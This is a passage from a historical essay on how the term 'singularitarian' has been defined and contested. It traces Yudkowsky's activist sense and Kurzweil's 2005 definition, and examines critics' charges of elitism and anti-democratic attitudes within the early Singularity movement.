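After Yudkowsky redefined "singularitarian", people still used it for believers in the Singularity, most often with Ray Kurzweil in mind. In March 2002 Hughes wrote of "singularitarians" such as Kurzweil, who compared the growth of computing power and memory with the capacity of the human brain and concluded that machine minds were close. For Hughes, this forecast alone made Kurzweil a singularitarian. Hughes had corresponded with Yudkowsky about the Singularity Institute two months earlier, so he had probably come across the activist sense, but he didn't use it.

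### Yudkowsky's case against Kurzweil

That June, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the SL4 list, suggested that Kurzweil was helping people understand the Singularity partly to nudge it in a better direction. Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that whenever he had raised the idea of influencing the Singularity, Kurzweil had met it with "blank incomprehension". He thought this was because Kurzweil wanted to convince audiences that the Singularity would happen. If Kurzweil told them that some action would improve the chances, they could infer that it might not happen without that action, and his forecast would look weaker.

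Yudkowsky also thought Kurzweil had the wrong concept of the Singularity. In an online chat with Vinge, Kurzweil had predicted superhuman AI in 2029 but did not expect the Singularity to start outrunning human understanding before 2040. At another meeting, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that think a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky found this bizarre, because a mind that fast would do a year's thinking every 32 seconds, yet Kurzweil expected the existing trend to continue for eleven years after such minds appeared. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil used "Singularity" for the ordinary progress of technology, which would produce superhuman minds without being changed by them.

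Kurzweil's answer is more reasonable than Yudkowsky allowed. Engineers already used computers to design better computers, so the historical trend includes some help from improving machines. But no machine could yet do the engineers' whole job, so nobody could tell from the trend what would happen once one could.

The complaint about activism comes from one side's account of a few conversations, and Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, counts against it. Its chapter on dangers has sections on defensive technologies and on protection from "unfriendly" strong AI, which are hard to reconcile with the claim that his outlook left no room for influencing the outcome. Yudkowsky granted that Kurzweil's publicity probably did more good than harm, since curious readers might search for "Singularity" and find the Institute. He said he would congratulate Kurzweil on his altruism once Kurzweil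 urged college students to enter relevant professions or gave some money to brain-modelling research.

### The definition of 2005

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He defined a singularitarian as anyone who understands the Singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". This definition is on the first page of chapter one, some 360 pages before the chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", a title that alludes to John F. Kennedy's speech in Berlin.

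Kurzweil used "understands" in a way that assumes the Singularity is coming. He wrote of the "obvious implications" of accelerating technology, and said it had taken him forty years to see what was right in front of him. On this usage, a critic who followed every step of his argument but rejected it would not have understood the Singularity. The second condition adds little to the first, because Kurzweil also held that truly understanding the Singularity changes how people see their own lives.

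Kurzweil did not require singularitarians to look forward to the Singularity. He called the period "neither utopian nor dystopian" and admitted that he was not entirely comfortable with all its consequences. A review in the magazine Philosophy Now, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, loosened the definition further, to anyone who seriously considers how important the Singularity will be for their own life. That definition could include people who were still undecided.

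The chapter's sections suggest that Kurzweil wanted people to reflect on whether those who merge with their machines would still be human, on consciousness, on personal identity, and on the Singularity as transcendence. In it, he calls himself a "patternist", someone who considers patterns of information the fundamental reality. The particles in his brain and body change within weeks, he argues, but their pattern continues. If a person is such a pattern, someone whose neurons were gradually replaced by artificial ones could survive the change, and death might be avoidable for anyone who lived long enough to have it done.

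Kurzweil drew practical conclusions. He had written a book with a doctor, Terry Grossman, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, and by the age of 62 he was taking up to 200 pills and supplements a day. He also hoped to talk to a re-creation of his father, who had died at 58. In an interview quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he argued that the copy would be more like his father than his father himself would be if he were still alive. A patternist has a reason to take this idea seriously, though few people would agree with it.

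Kurzweil's definition requires only thought, which would not have been enough to join Yudkowsky's movement. Study questions on Kurzweil's book at Oregon State University, for example, ask students what a Singularitarian is, whether they are one, and, if so, what their reflections have yielded.

### Exponential growth and the date of 2045

Kurzweil based his case for the Singularity on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that technology, like biological evolution, improves exponentially. He argued that most forecasters assume the present rate of change will stay constant, when it is actually doubling every decade. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000.

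His total comes out if each decade runs at twice the rate of the one before.

| Decade | Rate compared with 2000 | Years of progress in the decade | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 times | 20 | 20 |
| 2010s | 4 times | 40 | 60 |
| 2020s | 8 times | 80 | 140 |
| 2090s | 1,024 times | 10,240 | 20,460 |

The same method explains another of Kurzweil's figures. When a Nobel laureate told him that self-copying nanomachines were a hundred years away, he accepted the estimate but said that a hundred years of progress would take only 25. The table gives 60 years' worth by 2020, and five more years at eight times the old rate supply the other 40. If the rate rises smoothly instead of jumping each decade, the century's total falls to about 14,800 years, which makes no difference to his argument. The argument's main weakness is that nobody has an agreed way to measure a year of general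 progress, as they do for counting transistors, so it is hard to say what would show that the rate had failed to double.

Exponential growth doesn't determine a date for the Singularity either. An exponential curve rises by the same factor in every equal interval, so it has no particular point where growth takes off, and where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where barely noticeable growth becomes explosive, though he acknowledged that growth rates would remain finite and would only look vertical.

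Even if computing grew exactly as Kurzweil described, his date for the Singularity depended on how large a change he thought deserved the name. He chose 2045 because he estimated that the artificial intelligence created that year would be about a billion times as powerful as all the human intelligence of his own day. If computing capacity doubles every year, as he said it did, a threshold of a million times would move the date to about 2035, and a threshold of a thousand times would move it to about 2025.

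Kurzweil expected computers to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s, about fifteen years before his Singularity. Yudkowsky used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, so on Kurzweil's timetable, much of what Yudkowsky meant by it could happen before Kurzweil's Singularity began.

### Who counts under each definition

In the activist sense, a singularitarian is someone who wants greater-than-human intelligence and works for it. Kurzweil uses the word for someone who accepts a forecast and thinks about what it means for them, so a person can fit either definition without fitting the other.

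| Person | Activist sense | Kurzweil's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the forecast, improves her diet and plans for a much longer life | No | Yes |
| Works on a seed AI and never wonders how it will affect his own life | Yes | No |
| Works on superhuman AI but expects it to take 200 years | Yes | Doubtful, since Kurzweil's Singularity belongs to this century |
| Plans to become the first uploaded mind and leave everyone else behind | No | Yes |
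| Expects the Singularity, dreads it and campaigns to stop it | No | Yes |
| Follows the argument and thinks it is wrong | No | No |

Read literally, Kurzweil's definition of a singularitarian includes Bill Joy, though neither man is likely to have wanted that. Kurzweil thought that he and Joy were almost the only speakers at a 2003 Time magazine conference who took account of exponential change. Joy had thought hard about its consequences and wanted people to give up the technologies involved.

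Kurzweil is a borderline case under the activist definition. Yudkowsky didn't accept him as a singularitarian in 2002, but the Principles allowed "Singularity" to mean drastic change through accelerating technology, and counted persuasion as activism if it made the event more likely. An author who wrote long books to prepare people for the Singularity could plausibly qualify. Kurzweil is harder to classify as an activist because he thought the Singularity would come anyway. He compared inventing to surfing, in which success depends on anticipating the wave and catching it at the right moment. The comparison suggests that people have reason to study technological change but not to think they can cause it. He had already used it in *The Singularity*, an earlier piece for the website Edge.

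Kurzweil's sense also brought singularitarians closer to transhumanists. Yudkowsky's singularitarian could spend all his time on an AI and have no interest in changing himself. For Kurzweil, the Singularity would complete a merger between people and their technology and end the distinction between human and machine. Anyone who reflected on what that meant for their own life would have to think about longer life, brain implants and uploading, which were the transhumanists' usual subjects. Unlike a transhumanist, however, Kurzweil's singularitarian could expect these changes without approving of them.

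### How the earlier group responded

Yudkowsky kept to his own definition. In the comments on his essay *Guardians of the Gene Pool*, one reader remarked that most of the self-described singularitarians he had met seemed to be guarding a particular view of the future rather than seeking the truth. Yudkowsky doubted that another commenter, Caledonian, knew what a singularitarian was, and said he didn't recall him from the Institute's donor list or any of the mailing lists. He wrote that the term "denotes activism, not belief", just as an environmentalist is not someone who believes that the environment exists.

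The comparison with "environmentalist" is fair but limited, because some words for people who hold a view, such as "monarchist" and "pessimist", don't imply that they act on it. A second reader replied that an environmentalist believes in the *value* of the environment, which is also a belief. Yudkowsky answered that someone might value the environment and still prefer to pave it over with strip mines. That is a good reply, but it shows only that an environmentalist must care about the environment more than about mining, not that she must act.

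He then offered a compromise: anyone who meant something else could use "Singularian". *Simplify! A modest proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2000) mentions in passing that a member of the singularitarian mailing list had asked for a formal vote on whether to call the group "Singularitarians" or "Singularians". He was now offering everybody else the name the activists had rejected. In the same comment, he said that he had asked Mark Plus for ownership of "Singularitarian", and readers reacted badly. Several asked how anyone could own a word, and one wondered whether he was joking.

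Yudkowsky seems to have eventually accepted that he had lost the argument over the word's meaning. According to the LessWrong wiki, he suggested, "perhaps facetiously", that people who held to the original activist stance should call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". The remark survives only in this second-hand form, last edited in January 2013, so it may have been only a joke. Still, it implies that activists now needed an adjective to distinguish themselves. The wiki's editors had been undecided about the definition. Some drafts in the Alignment Forum's revision history define singularitarianism as a belief that the Singularity is desirable and achievable in the near future, and list Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Bostrom together as its leading figures.

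Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's media director, had a stricter idea of the Singularity than Kurzweil did. He expected a "fundamental discontinuity" when the first transhuman intelligence began to improve itself repeatedly, and said he could not even begin to predict what it would be like. Kurzweil used this as the epigraph to his section on exponential growth. It fits poorly there, because Anissimov was describing a break that follows from one invention, while Kurzweil argues in that section for a smooth curve that anyone could extend to the end of the century.

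In a 2010 post, Anissimov criticised transhumanists who took large numbers of supplements and waited for technology to make them immortal. He advised them to exercise and, if they liked, sign up to be frozen after death, because relying on technology for everything was unrealistic until nanotechnology could repair bodies molecule by molecule. Max More had made much the same complaint eight years earlier. *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, on the blog Weird Things, presented Anissimov's post as a rebuke to Kurzweil's admirers, but he was answering an article by one over-optimistic transhumanist. The blogger himself warned against reading Anissimov's post as a schism or as the Institute's official position.

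Open attacks on Kurzweil were unusual. The same blog's August 2010 post *the subtle love-hate relationship with ray kurzweil* described how singularitarian and transhumanist writers usually responded when experts criticised him. They praised his intelligence and diligence, conceded that his predictions could be a little aggressive, and then gave a more cautious estimate of their own. These writers had good reason to be tactful, since Kurzweil brought their subject far more attention than they could.

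### The Singularity Summits and Singularity University

The Institute had itself helped to link Kurzweil's name with its own. In 2006 it launched an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. The first was at Stanford University, and its speakers included Bostrom, More and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Kurzweil was on the programme at all seven Summits between 2006 and 2012, and Yudkowsky, whose institute ran them, was on it at five.

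In *The Singularity Wars*, a history of these organisations, Joshua Fox (2013), a supporter of the Institute, called the Summit "always off-topic" for the Institute. Speakers talked about whatever advanced technology interested them, and only a few discussed an intelligence explosion. Fox thought the Summit worked as publicity, because well-known scientists lent the Institute credibility by appearing there. The drawback was that the audience heard "Singularity" used for almost any exciting technology. One reader commented that it had been bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't agree with the Institute.

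Kurzweil was also on the Institute's board for a time, but this is weak evidence that he had joined the activists. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in 2011, replied to Fox that Kurzweil had attended one board meeting at most. As far as Muehlhauser could tell from the minutes, there had been a misunderstanding, and for most of his time on the board Kurzweil hadn't known he was on it.

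Kurzweil's own project, Singularity University, was founded in 2008 to teach and encourage the use of new technology for humanity's benefit. Fox wrote that it had little to do with the Singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, because its courses dealt with the next few years and not the 2040s. Yudkowsky called what it did "technoyay". Muehlhauser thought the University would object to Fox's description, because helping people contribute to accelerating change is reasonable if that change leads to the Singularity. Fox conceded that "Singularity" could now mean accelerating change in general, and that the University was therefore doing Singularity work.

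By then the University had bought the Summit and the "Singularity" brand from the Institute, which became MIRI. The sale left the activists without the name from which they had made "singularitarian", though nobody could sell that word itself. Fox admired how amicably the two sides had settled the matter and thought it was "time to stop using the word" Singularity.

Outsiders had long since stopped distinguishing the two groups. Horgan, who spoke at the 2008 Summit, interviewed Yudkowsky that year and later admitted that the conversation had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. Time's 2011 cover story on Kurzweil, *2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal*, reported on the 2010 Summit and called people who shared the outlook "Singularitarians". Readers who met the word there would have associated it with Kurzweil's exponential curves, his supplements and the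 year 2045.

That spring, Wikipedia (2011) listed all three senses: Plus's believer, Yudkowsky's activist, and Kurzweil's person who has reflected on the Singularity. It also gave Kurzweil's date for the Singularity. The entry presented the activist sense as a redefinition that had replaced Plus's, but didn't explain how to tell which of the other two a writer meant.

### Wood's "Singularitarian Stance"

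David Wood, a British futurist, is one of the few people who have recently adopted the word "singularitarian" for themselves, and he has it on his business card. In *The Singularitarian Stance*, published on his website Transpolitica, he ties the word to the views that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would fundamentally change human existence, and would be very hard for people to control. By AGI he means AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as a human. He thinks some of the possible outcomes would be terrible for people and others would be wonderful.

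Wood gives no date. Kurzweil thought that a smooth trend made the future predictable, whereas Wood thinks that sudden breakthroughs make it unpredictable. His example is Lord Kelvin, who said in 1902 that no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel in 1909, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed the Atlantic in 1919. Wood infers that AI progress expected to take a century might take ten years. The example is a good reason to distrust confident denials, but it doesn't show that a breakthrough is near, and Wood claims only that nobody should rule one out.

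Wood also argues against "superethics", his term for the idea that a superintelligence would automatically be good. He points out that clever people are not always ethical, and that an AGI might reach moral conclusions that people would hate. It might also have defects, or its makers might have prevented it from refusing a harmful order. In 1998, Yudkowsky trusted a superintelligence to do what was right, so he would have had trouble endorsing Wood's statement. He could probably endorse it now, although he campaigns against superintelligence.

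This is possible because Wood's singularitarian need not want AGI or work towards it. Wood argues that people must deal with the dangers before an AGI exists, but he treats this as what sensible people will do once they hold these views, not as a condition of being a singularitarian. His sense is therefore a version of the believer sense that adds danger and leaves out the date.

### When did the movement begin?

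*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces present-day expectations about AI back to singularitarianism, which it says emerged as "a self-conscious movement in the early 1980s and 1990s". As evidence, it cites Vinge's short 1983 article and his 1993 paper.

Those texts date the idea, but a self-conscious movement needs people who regard themselves as members, and the word "singularitarian" did not exist in 1983. Mark Plus coined it in 1991 but did not develop it. Yudkowsky was calling himself a singularitarian by December 1998, announced a mailing list for singularitarians in April 1999, and published the Principles and founded the Institute in 2000. So dating the movement to "the 1990s" is right only for the last year or so of the decade, and "the early 1980s" is about fifteen years too early.

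Fisher and Severini's starting date is hard to defend even if they meant a school of thought rather than an organised group, because they themselves describe earlier versions of the idea. The historian Henry Adams proposed a law of acceleration in 1904, based on the growth of coal extraction, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The history begins in 1999 if it requires a named group, but no later than Adams if ideas are enough.

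The early date suits their aim of explaining why so many people treat transformative AI as inevitable. They take Vinge and Kurzweil as their main examples and call Kurzweil an "avowed Singularitarian", which he is by his own definition. But Yudkowsky had insisted that a singularity would happen only if people made it happen, so he fits poorly as the movement's founder in a history centred on inevitability.

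Other recent writers also define the word by belief. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, about an acronym critics use for a group of Silicon Valley beliefs, defines singularitarianism as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. Globaia's guide to the same beliefs names Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as the leading figures and says both expected humans and machines to merge, which was Kurzweil's view much more than Yudkowsky's. It gives two dates for singularitarianism, 1991 for the word and 2005 for Kurzweil's bestseller, but omits the year Yudkowsky published the Principles.

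## Elitism and isolation: the charges and the evidence

Critics accused singularitarians of admitting only a chosen few, of expecting only an elite to benefit from the Singularity, of withdrawing from politics and the public, and of deferring to one man. They often combined these accusations, but each needs its own evidence. For example, a mailing list can be hard to join even if its members hope to benefit everyone, and a group that is open to anyone may still take its opinions from its founder.

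Hughes reported a complaint of "escapism", and Dale Carrico, a critic trained in rhetoric, complained of "separatism and alienation", though nobody in these disputes wrote "isolationist".

### A reputation older than the movement

Some of the reputation came from the Extropians. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995) profiled them in The Observer under a heading that called them a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". The following year the writer Paulina Borsook debated Max More on HotWired, Wired magazine's website. In *Posthumanity debate on HotWired* (1996), More called her an "anti-transhumanist" and urged transhumans "of all stripes" to support him in the readers' comments. Four days later, in *HotWired posthuman debate* (1996), he reported that the debate had drawn more comments than any earlier one at the same stage.

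According to Hughes, Borsook accused More of selfishness, elitism and escapism. She later published *Cyberselfish*, a book attacking the libertarian culture of the high-tech industry. Her 1996 criticism can't have been about singularitarians, because Yudkowsky did not announce a mailing list for them until April 1999.

The roboticist Hans Moravec did particular harm to the Extropians' image. For his book *Escape Velocity*, the critic Mark Dery asked him what moving minds into computers would mean for the billions of people who didn't own one. A subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list paraphrased Moravec's answer as "tough luck for them", since humans were becoming obsolete. Another subscriber, Lyle Burkhead, thought the public now saw Moravec as the typical Extropian, someone who "wants to become a cyborg and destroy the world". Max More replied that the public had no perception of Extropians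 at all. He thought the few people who did have one would have formed a much better one from Wired's article, which had brought him over 400 e-mails, than from Dery's book.

In March 2002 Hughes wrote that the Extropians might struggle to find corporate backers because of their stigma as "an elitist, kooky cult centered on the thinking of one man". He evidently meant More. Carrico later made much the same charge against singularitarians and Yudkowsky.

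It was partly fair to extend these charges from the Extropians to the singularitarians. Yudkowsky called the Extropians' list the "original parent" of his own and advertised for members there. A critic who found the Extropians' list full of young libertarian men had some reason to expect the same of Yudkowsky's, but she would still have needed to look at how his list worked.

### The "sing" list

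The best evidence that singularitarians were exclusive is the charter of Yudkowsky's 1999 mailing list (address "sing"). Nobody could join without his approval. Applicants he didn't know had to send the first message they meant to post, a link showing why members "should be begging you to join", or an account of themselves. The account had to cover how long they had known about the Singularity, which projects interested them, what resources or skills they offered, what they had written, and who could vouch for them. Yudkowsky asked people not to be insulted if he turned them down.

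He was looking for people with time, brains, influence or money, and he said openly that his standards would not be "fair", because they would follow supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains and little money, so he would relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who thought they might be interested. Enthusiasts with nothing scarce to offer would face the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and "general cluefulness".

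Messages were semi-confidential unless the sender had marked them as public, so members could not quote them or discuss their ideas with friends. Yudkowsky would remove anyone who publicised private messages, went off topic, or could not spell or reason properly. He also excluded philosophy, ethics, self-improvement techniques, and the question of "whether a future is desirable in principle". A member could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal, but had to take any argument about the principle itself to the Extropians' list.

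In explaining these rules, Yudkowsky cited complaints that the Extropians' list had too little discussion of what to do now, too many poor messages, and no participants with the resources to do anything. He wanted to attract "Internet tycoons", AI researchers and science fiction authors, who might have only a slight interest in the Singularity and would not put up with much nonsense. His "nightmare scenario" was that a crowd of "enthusiastic idiots" would arrive first, argue with every message and drive the serious members away. Confidentiality would let people mention a business idea or their income without making it public. He also hoped that penniless enthusiasts would pick up some pragmatism from the tycoons, who would in turn pick up some dedication.

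The charge of exclusiveness is true of this list. However, Yudkowsky selected people for their usefulness, and a committed singularitarian with no money faced a harder test than a rich person with a passing interest. People looking for investors behave this way, whereas a sect would more likely have put belief first.

Being on the list was also different from being a singularitarian. Yudkowsky wrote that controlling the membership gave him no authority to decide who was one, "only the job of guessing". Outsiders could ask a member to forward a message, which he recommended as a good way to show that they belonged. He referred people he removed to the Extropians' list, where newcomers got a warmer welcome. Subscribers there also had to accept a set of rules, but in 1996 the list's introduction said that anyone who liked its ideas "may already be an Extropian".

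The secrecy and the ban on discussing ethics are more troubling than the vetting. These people meant to bring about, as fast as possible, an event that they expected to transform everybody's life, so their secrecy is harder to justify than a company's. Yudkowsky specifically allowed them to discuss anything about the Singularity that was too sensitive to discuss in public, including how to cause it, but they had to go elsewhere to discuss whether they should. In 1999 he still trusted any superintelligence to do what was right. This was a philosophical mistake, and under his rules "sing" was the wrong place to argue about it.

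### SL4 and the search for helpers

In the early 2000s singularitarians met on SL4, a mailing list named after the highest "shock level" on Yudkowsky's scale of futurist ideas. SL4 was much easier to approach than "sing", though its name suggested that it was not for beginners. Worley sent readers of his FAQ who had more questions to SL4 or the Extropians' list, and asked only that they read or search the archives first.

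SL4 also held live chats, which don't suggest a closed society. In 2004 it published the chat times in Atlanta time, which it also called "Singularity Standard Time", with instructions for connecting. It assured visitors alarmed by a message about checking their identity that the server "isn't looking up your credit history or anything". The Extropy Institute and several other organisations used the same server, so visitors would also see those groups' chat rooms.

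Worley was selective in a different way, because he wanted helpers rather than converts, though he expected the ideas to reach everyone else on their own eventually. He told readers who were amazed by the idea and wanted to join that they should first educate themselves and then consult a to-do list.

His FAQ also contains the movement's most direct denial that it had an elite. He wrote that political parties show off famous supporters to exploit a "vulgar" public's interest in celebrity. Singularitarians, he said, cared more about ideas than people, so "our elite are ideas", such as the Singularity and Friendly AI. He added that some well-known people were singularitarians, but he wouldn't say who.

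This is snobbish about the public, and so is his description of singularitarians as "generally intelligent". But looking for skilled helpers is normal for a research project. Worley also told readers that singularitarian ideas might have real holes and invited them to "shoot away", preferably after reading more than his FAQ. Anyone could criticize the ideas without applying for membership.

### Who would benefit

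In the first version of his survey of transhumanist politics, Hughes wrote that the Singularity would "elevate the techno-savvy elite while most likely wiping out everybody else". He added that people could best protect themselves by staying on the cutting edge of technology and working individually to become posthuman.

Yudkowsky answered on 6 January 2002 that the claim about an elite contradicted the Institute's literature, the moral content of *Creating Friendly AI*, discussions on SL4, and the humanistic reasons that most people gave for getting involved. It also contradicted his Principles, which required singularitarians to share whatever fate they expected for everyone else. He acknowledged that a few people, such as D. den Otter, thought as Hughes described, but he could think of only two and said that they had found very little agreement. He wrote that such people soon ended up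 on the margins of singularitarian communities because they professed no interest in acting as a group.

Yudkowsky's sources are good evidence of what singularitarians hoped for. If Hughes was reporting what singularitarians expected, he was wrong about nearly everyone on record. Their good intentions wouldn't refute a forecast of his own, because a superintelligence might not turn out as its makers intended, though he would still have needed a reason to think it would spare people who were good with computers.

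The two cases are a minimum, because someone who planned to leave the rest of humanity behind would have had good reason not to announce it on a mailing list. Yudkowsky was also defending his own movement, so a count from somebody else would be better. Still, Hughes, who made the accusation, named no singularitarian who held the view.

### What Hughes changed

Hughes published version 2.0 in March 2002. The passages that Yudkowsky had quoted in January show how he revised the part about the Singularity.

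| Subject | First version, as Yudkowsky quoted it | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who expects a Singularity | "Most extropians" | "Most transhumanists" |
| What it is | An "abrupt rupture" in social life | A "rupture" in social life |
| Source of the belief | A millenarian impulse | Rational argument, together with the appeal of apocalypse and redemption |
| Collective action | Not required | Not required |
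| Who benefits | A "techno-savvy elite" | A "techno-savvy elite" |
| Whose best insurance is to become posthuman | "One's" | "The extropian's" |

He conceded a point about the rational grounds for the belief, but repeated his claims about elites and collective action almost word for word after Yudkowsky had answered both.

Yudkowsky had also complained that Hughes was criticizing the wrong people. Hughes wanted to discredit the libertarian Extropians, but the people interested in the Singularity included progressives such as the writer Damien Broderick and Ben Goertzel. Hughes addressed this complaint in one revision, which described the strategy of individual survival as the Extropians' own. But he also broadened a claim about the Extropians by attributing apocalyptic expectations to most transhumanists instead of most Extropians.

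In version 2.0, Hughes also supported the claim about an elite with a remark by Moravec, whom he identified as a member of the Extropians' board. Yudkowsky's quotations don't include this example. Asked about the social effects of intelligent robots, Moravec had said that what people did was unimportant, because they would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". The remark is callous, but it doesn't support the claim, because Moravec expected machines to supersede all humans, including those who understood technology.

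The matter was important to Hughes because, as he explained in the abstract of *The Politics of Transhumanism*, he wanted transhumanists to leave their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" behind and use government to make new technologies safe and fair, so that more people would support them. Whether singularitarians and Extropians were the same people didn't matter much for that purpose, since he thought the idea of a Singularity discouraged political work by anyone who held it.

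### Collective action and democracy

Hughes thought the Singularity appealed to libertarians because, like the Second Coming, "it does not require any specific collective action". Yudkowsky replied by asking whether Hughes thought people at the Singularity Institute were "knitting sweaters".

Hughes used "collective action" to mean broad movements that could win political support, while Yudkowsky used it to mean a small group of people working on a common project. The Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was collective action in his sense, and he held that a Singularity would happen only if people made it happen. Hughes was therefore wrong to suggest that singularitarians were waiting for rescue, but right that they saw no need for a mass movement.

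The evidence also does not show that singularitarians ignored danger. Hughes had written that people on the Extropians' list generally dismissed the risks of new technology, and he linked this to belief in the Singularity. Yudkowsky pointed to a debate on the list about how to keep self-copying nanomachines under control, and claimed that he had been the most worried participant.

Singularitarians also wanted to reach the public. Popularising the Singularity was the first topic on the agenda of the "sing" list. Yudkowsky promised to post data on how the average Internet user reacted to the idea, and he invited members to share what they had learned from giving interviews.

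Singularitarians were much less willing to let the public decide. Worley told readers who worried about trusting their future to others to learn about the Singularity and help make it safe, but he offered them no way to refuse it on behalf of their society.

Yudkowsky was blunter in May 2003, when he argued on SL4 with Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin, about whether the Institute's analysis of Friendly AI was flawed. "There is no divine right of democracy," he wrote. He said that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew, and that democracy had "known bugs" that would result in "predictable kills" in a Singularity. Hibbard preserved only an excerpt, so some context is missing, but the excerpt clearly shows Yudkowsky's distrust of elected government.

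A legislature could reasonably be doubted as a judge of an AI's design, but a small private institute might also judge it badly, and voters could not remove its staff if it did. Yudkowsky said that people armed with "the holy indignation of the voters" lacked the humility to survive a Singularity, but the same worry applies to anyone who proposes to manage a Singularity without asking voters.

### Carrico's criticism

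Dale Carrico made this the centre of his attack. In *The Singularity Won't Save You* (2007), he argued that singularitarians had two ways of answering worries about democracy. They could trust the superintelligence to save everyone, or they could say that the danger was urgent enough to justify "reluctant" rule by experts in everybody's interest. He thought the second amounted to casting themselves as the saviours.

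Carrico was answering Michael Anissimov, who had argued that smarter beings would find better ways to run a sustainable civilisation, such as fusion power and solar panels in space, and would build them much faster than people could. Carrico replied that people were already intelligent enough to do these things, but greedy, short-sighted politics prevented them. If politics is the obstacle, a superintelligence that respected human decisions would face the same obstacle, and one that overrode them would be a dictator. But some problems, such as curing ageing, may be beyond human scientists even under the best government.

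That October, in *democracy at thetranshumapalooza* (2007), Carrico accused several groups of futurists, including singularitarians, of a tendency to "separatism and alienation" and of a "self-appointed technocratic elitism" that devalued democratic debate. In *Superlative Church* (2007) he attributed these problems to people building an identity around one imagined future. He argued that such people start to treat disagreement about that future as persecution, and then find it hard to discuss openly which future would be best, even if they sincerely believe in democracy. He therefore described the harm as "often more structural than intentional".

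The argument is plausible but hard to test. If the effect doesn't depend on what people intend, singularitarians can't refute the argument by saying they support democracy. Carrico needed to show what they had done, but much of his evidence was about transhumanists in general. He quoted a journalist's report of a World Transhumanist Association conference in Chicago, where the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that "ordinary citizens wouldn't know what to do with eternal life". One commenter, a co-founder of a life-extension advocacy group, called Minsky "extremely crabby and elitist" and challenged anyone to find another transhumanist who agreed with him.

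Another commenter, Anne Corwin, thought Carrico might be mistaking shared interests and an unusual way of talking for elitism. She wrote that transhumanism was "basically a kind of Nerd Clique". Many of its members, she said, had grown up among children who didn't care about robots or physics, and had made up their own vocabulary because they thought nobody else was interested. This explains the jargon well, and some of the separateness. It doesn't address the complaint about experts making everyone's decisions, which has little to do with the experts' childhoods.

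Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist who often argued with Carrico, objected to his tone. He compared Carrico's attitude to homophobia because he thought Carrico was excluding people from politics over an unrelated personal preference, though he conceded that the degree of suffering was very different. The comparison rather supports what Carrico had said about identity and persecution. But Carrico had also made a calm discussion less likely by mocking these people's supposed "Robot God".

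Anissimov gave a better reply in the comments on *Superlativity as Anti-Democratizing* (2007). He said that supporters of advanced AI and nanotechnology were lobbying the public, and that if they succeeded, it would show they had no intention of bypassing democratic politics. He said it would be "another legitimate decision" for a society to reject these technologies altogether. In 2000, however, Yudkowsky had been prepared to evade regulation and move the project abroad.

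Anissimov's position was awkward because he asked for the public's support but hoped, in the same comment, that not too many people would take self-improving AI seriously, since more projects would mean more danger. Richard Jones, a British nanotechnology researcher, also doubted that the public would give that support. The studies of public attitudes he knew of gave no evidence that a majority would fund such work, and in his experience people did not react very positively to grand claims about technology.

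Carrico repeated the charge in *The Anti-Democratizing Politics of Superlativity* (2008), writing that defensiveness could lead marginal groups to adopt a "separatist and authoritarian organizational culture" under a "priestly elite". A commenter asked him for cases of transhumanists who advocated bypassing democracy, other than "some widely-ignored crank on a mailing list or blog". The request was fair, and the best answer would have been Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 and his 2003 remarks about Congress, because he founded the Institute and singularitarians did not ignore him.

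A writer for The New Atlantis praised one of Carrico's "rants" but said that repeatedly talking about "Robot Cultists" made him "sound as insular as his targets". The writer also pointed out that more transhumanists wanted biological enhancement than wanted robots and AI. That is a good defence of transhumanists but not of singularitarians, whose main project was usually AI.

The charge of separatism is the weakest part of Carrico's case, and his own blog contains evidence against it. In *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), he called Anissimov a "welcome Commenter" with whom he regularly sparred, though he was cooler about Yudkowsky. Anissimov's example alone doesn't prove that the whole community was outgoing, but Yudkowsky had also answered Hughes in public. People who wanted to isolate themselves would hardly have spent so much time arguing with their critics.

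### Deference to one man

In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), Carrico called Yudkowsky a "would-be Singularitarian guru". Someone on the Extropians' list had already hinted at the same suspicion in 2000 by joking about "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky had given people grounds for it by founding the Institute, writing the Principles, deciding who could join the first singularitarian mailing list, and saying that he had asked Mark Plus for ownership of the movement's name.

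Yudkowsky also repeatedly denied having authority over other singularitarians. In the charter of "sing", he described his idea of the list as "only one opinion". Members were supposed to win at least 80 per cent support in a vote before saying what singularitarians thought, and even then the result bound nobody. In the Principles, he wrote that a singularitarian was a friend of the Singularity "rather than Singularitarianism".

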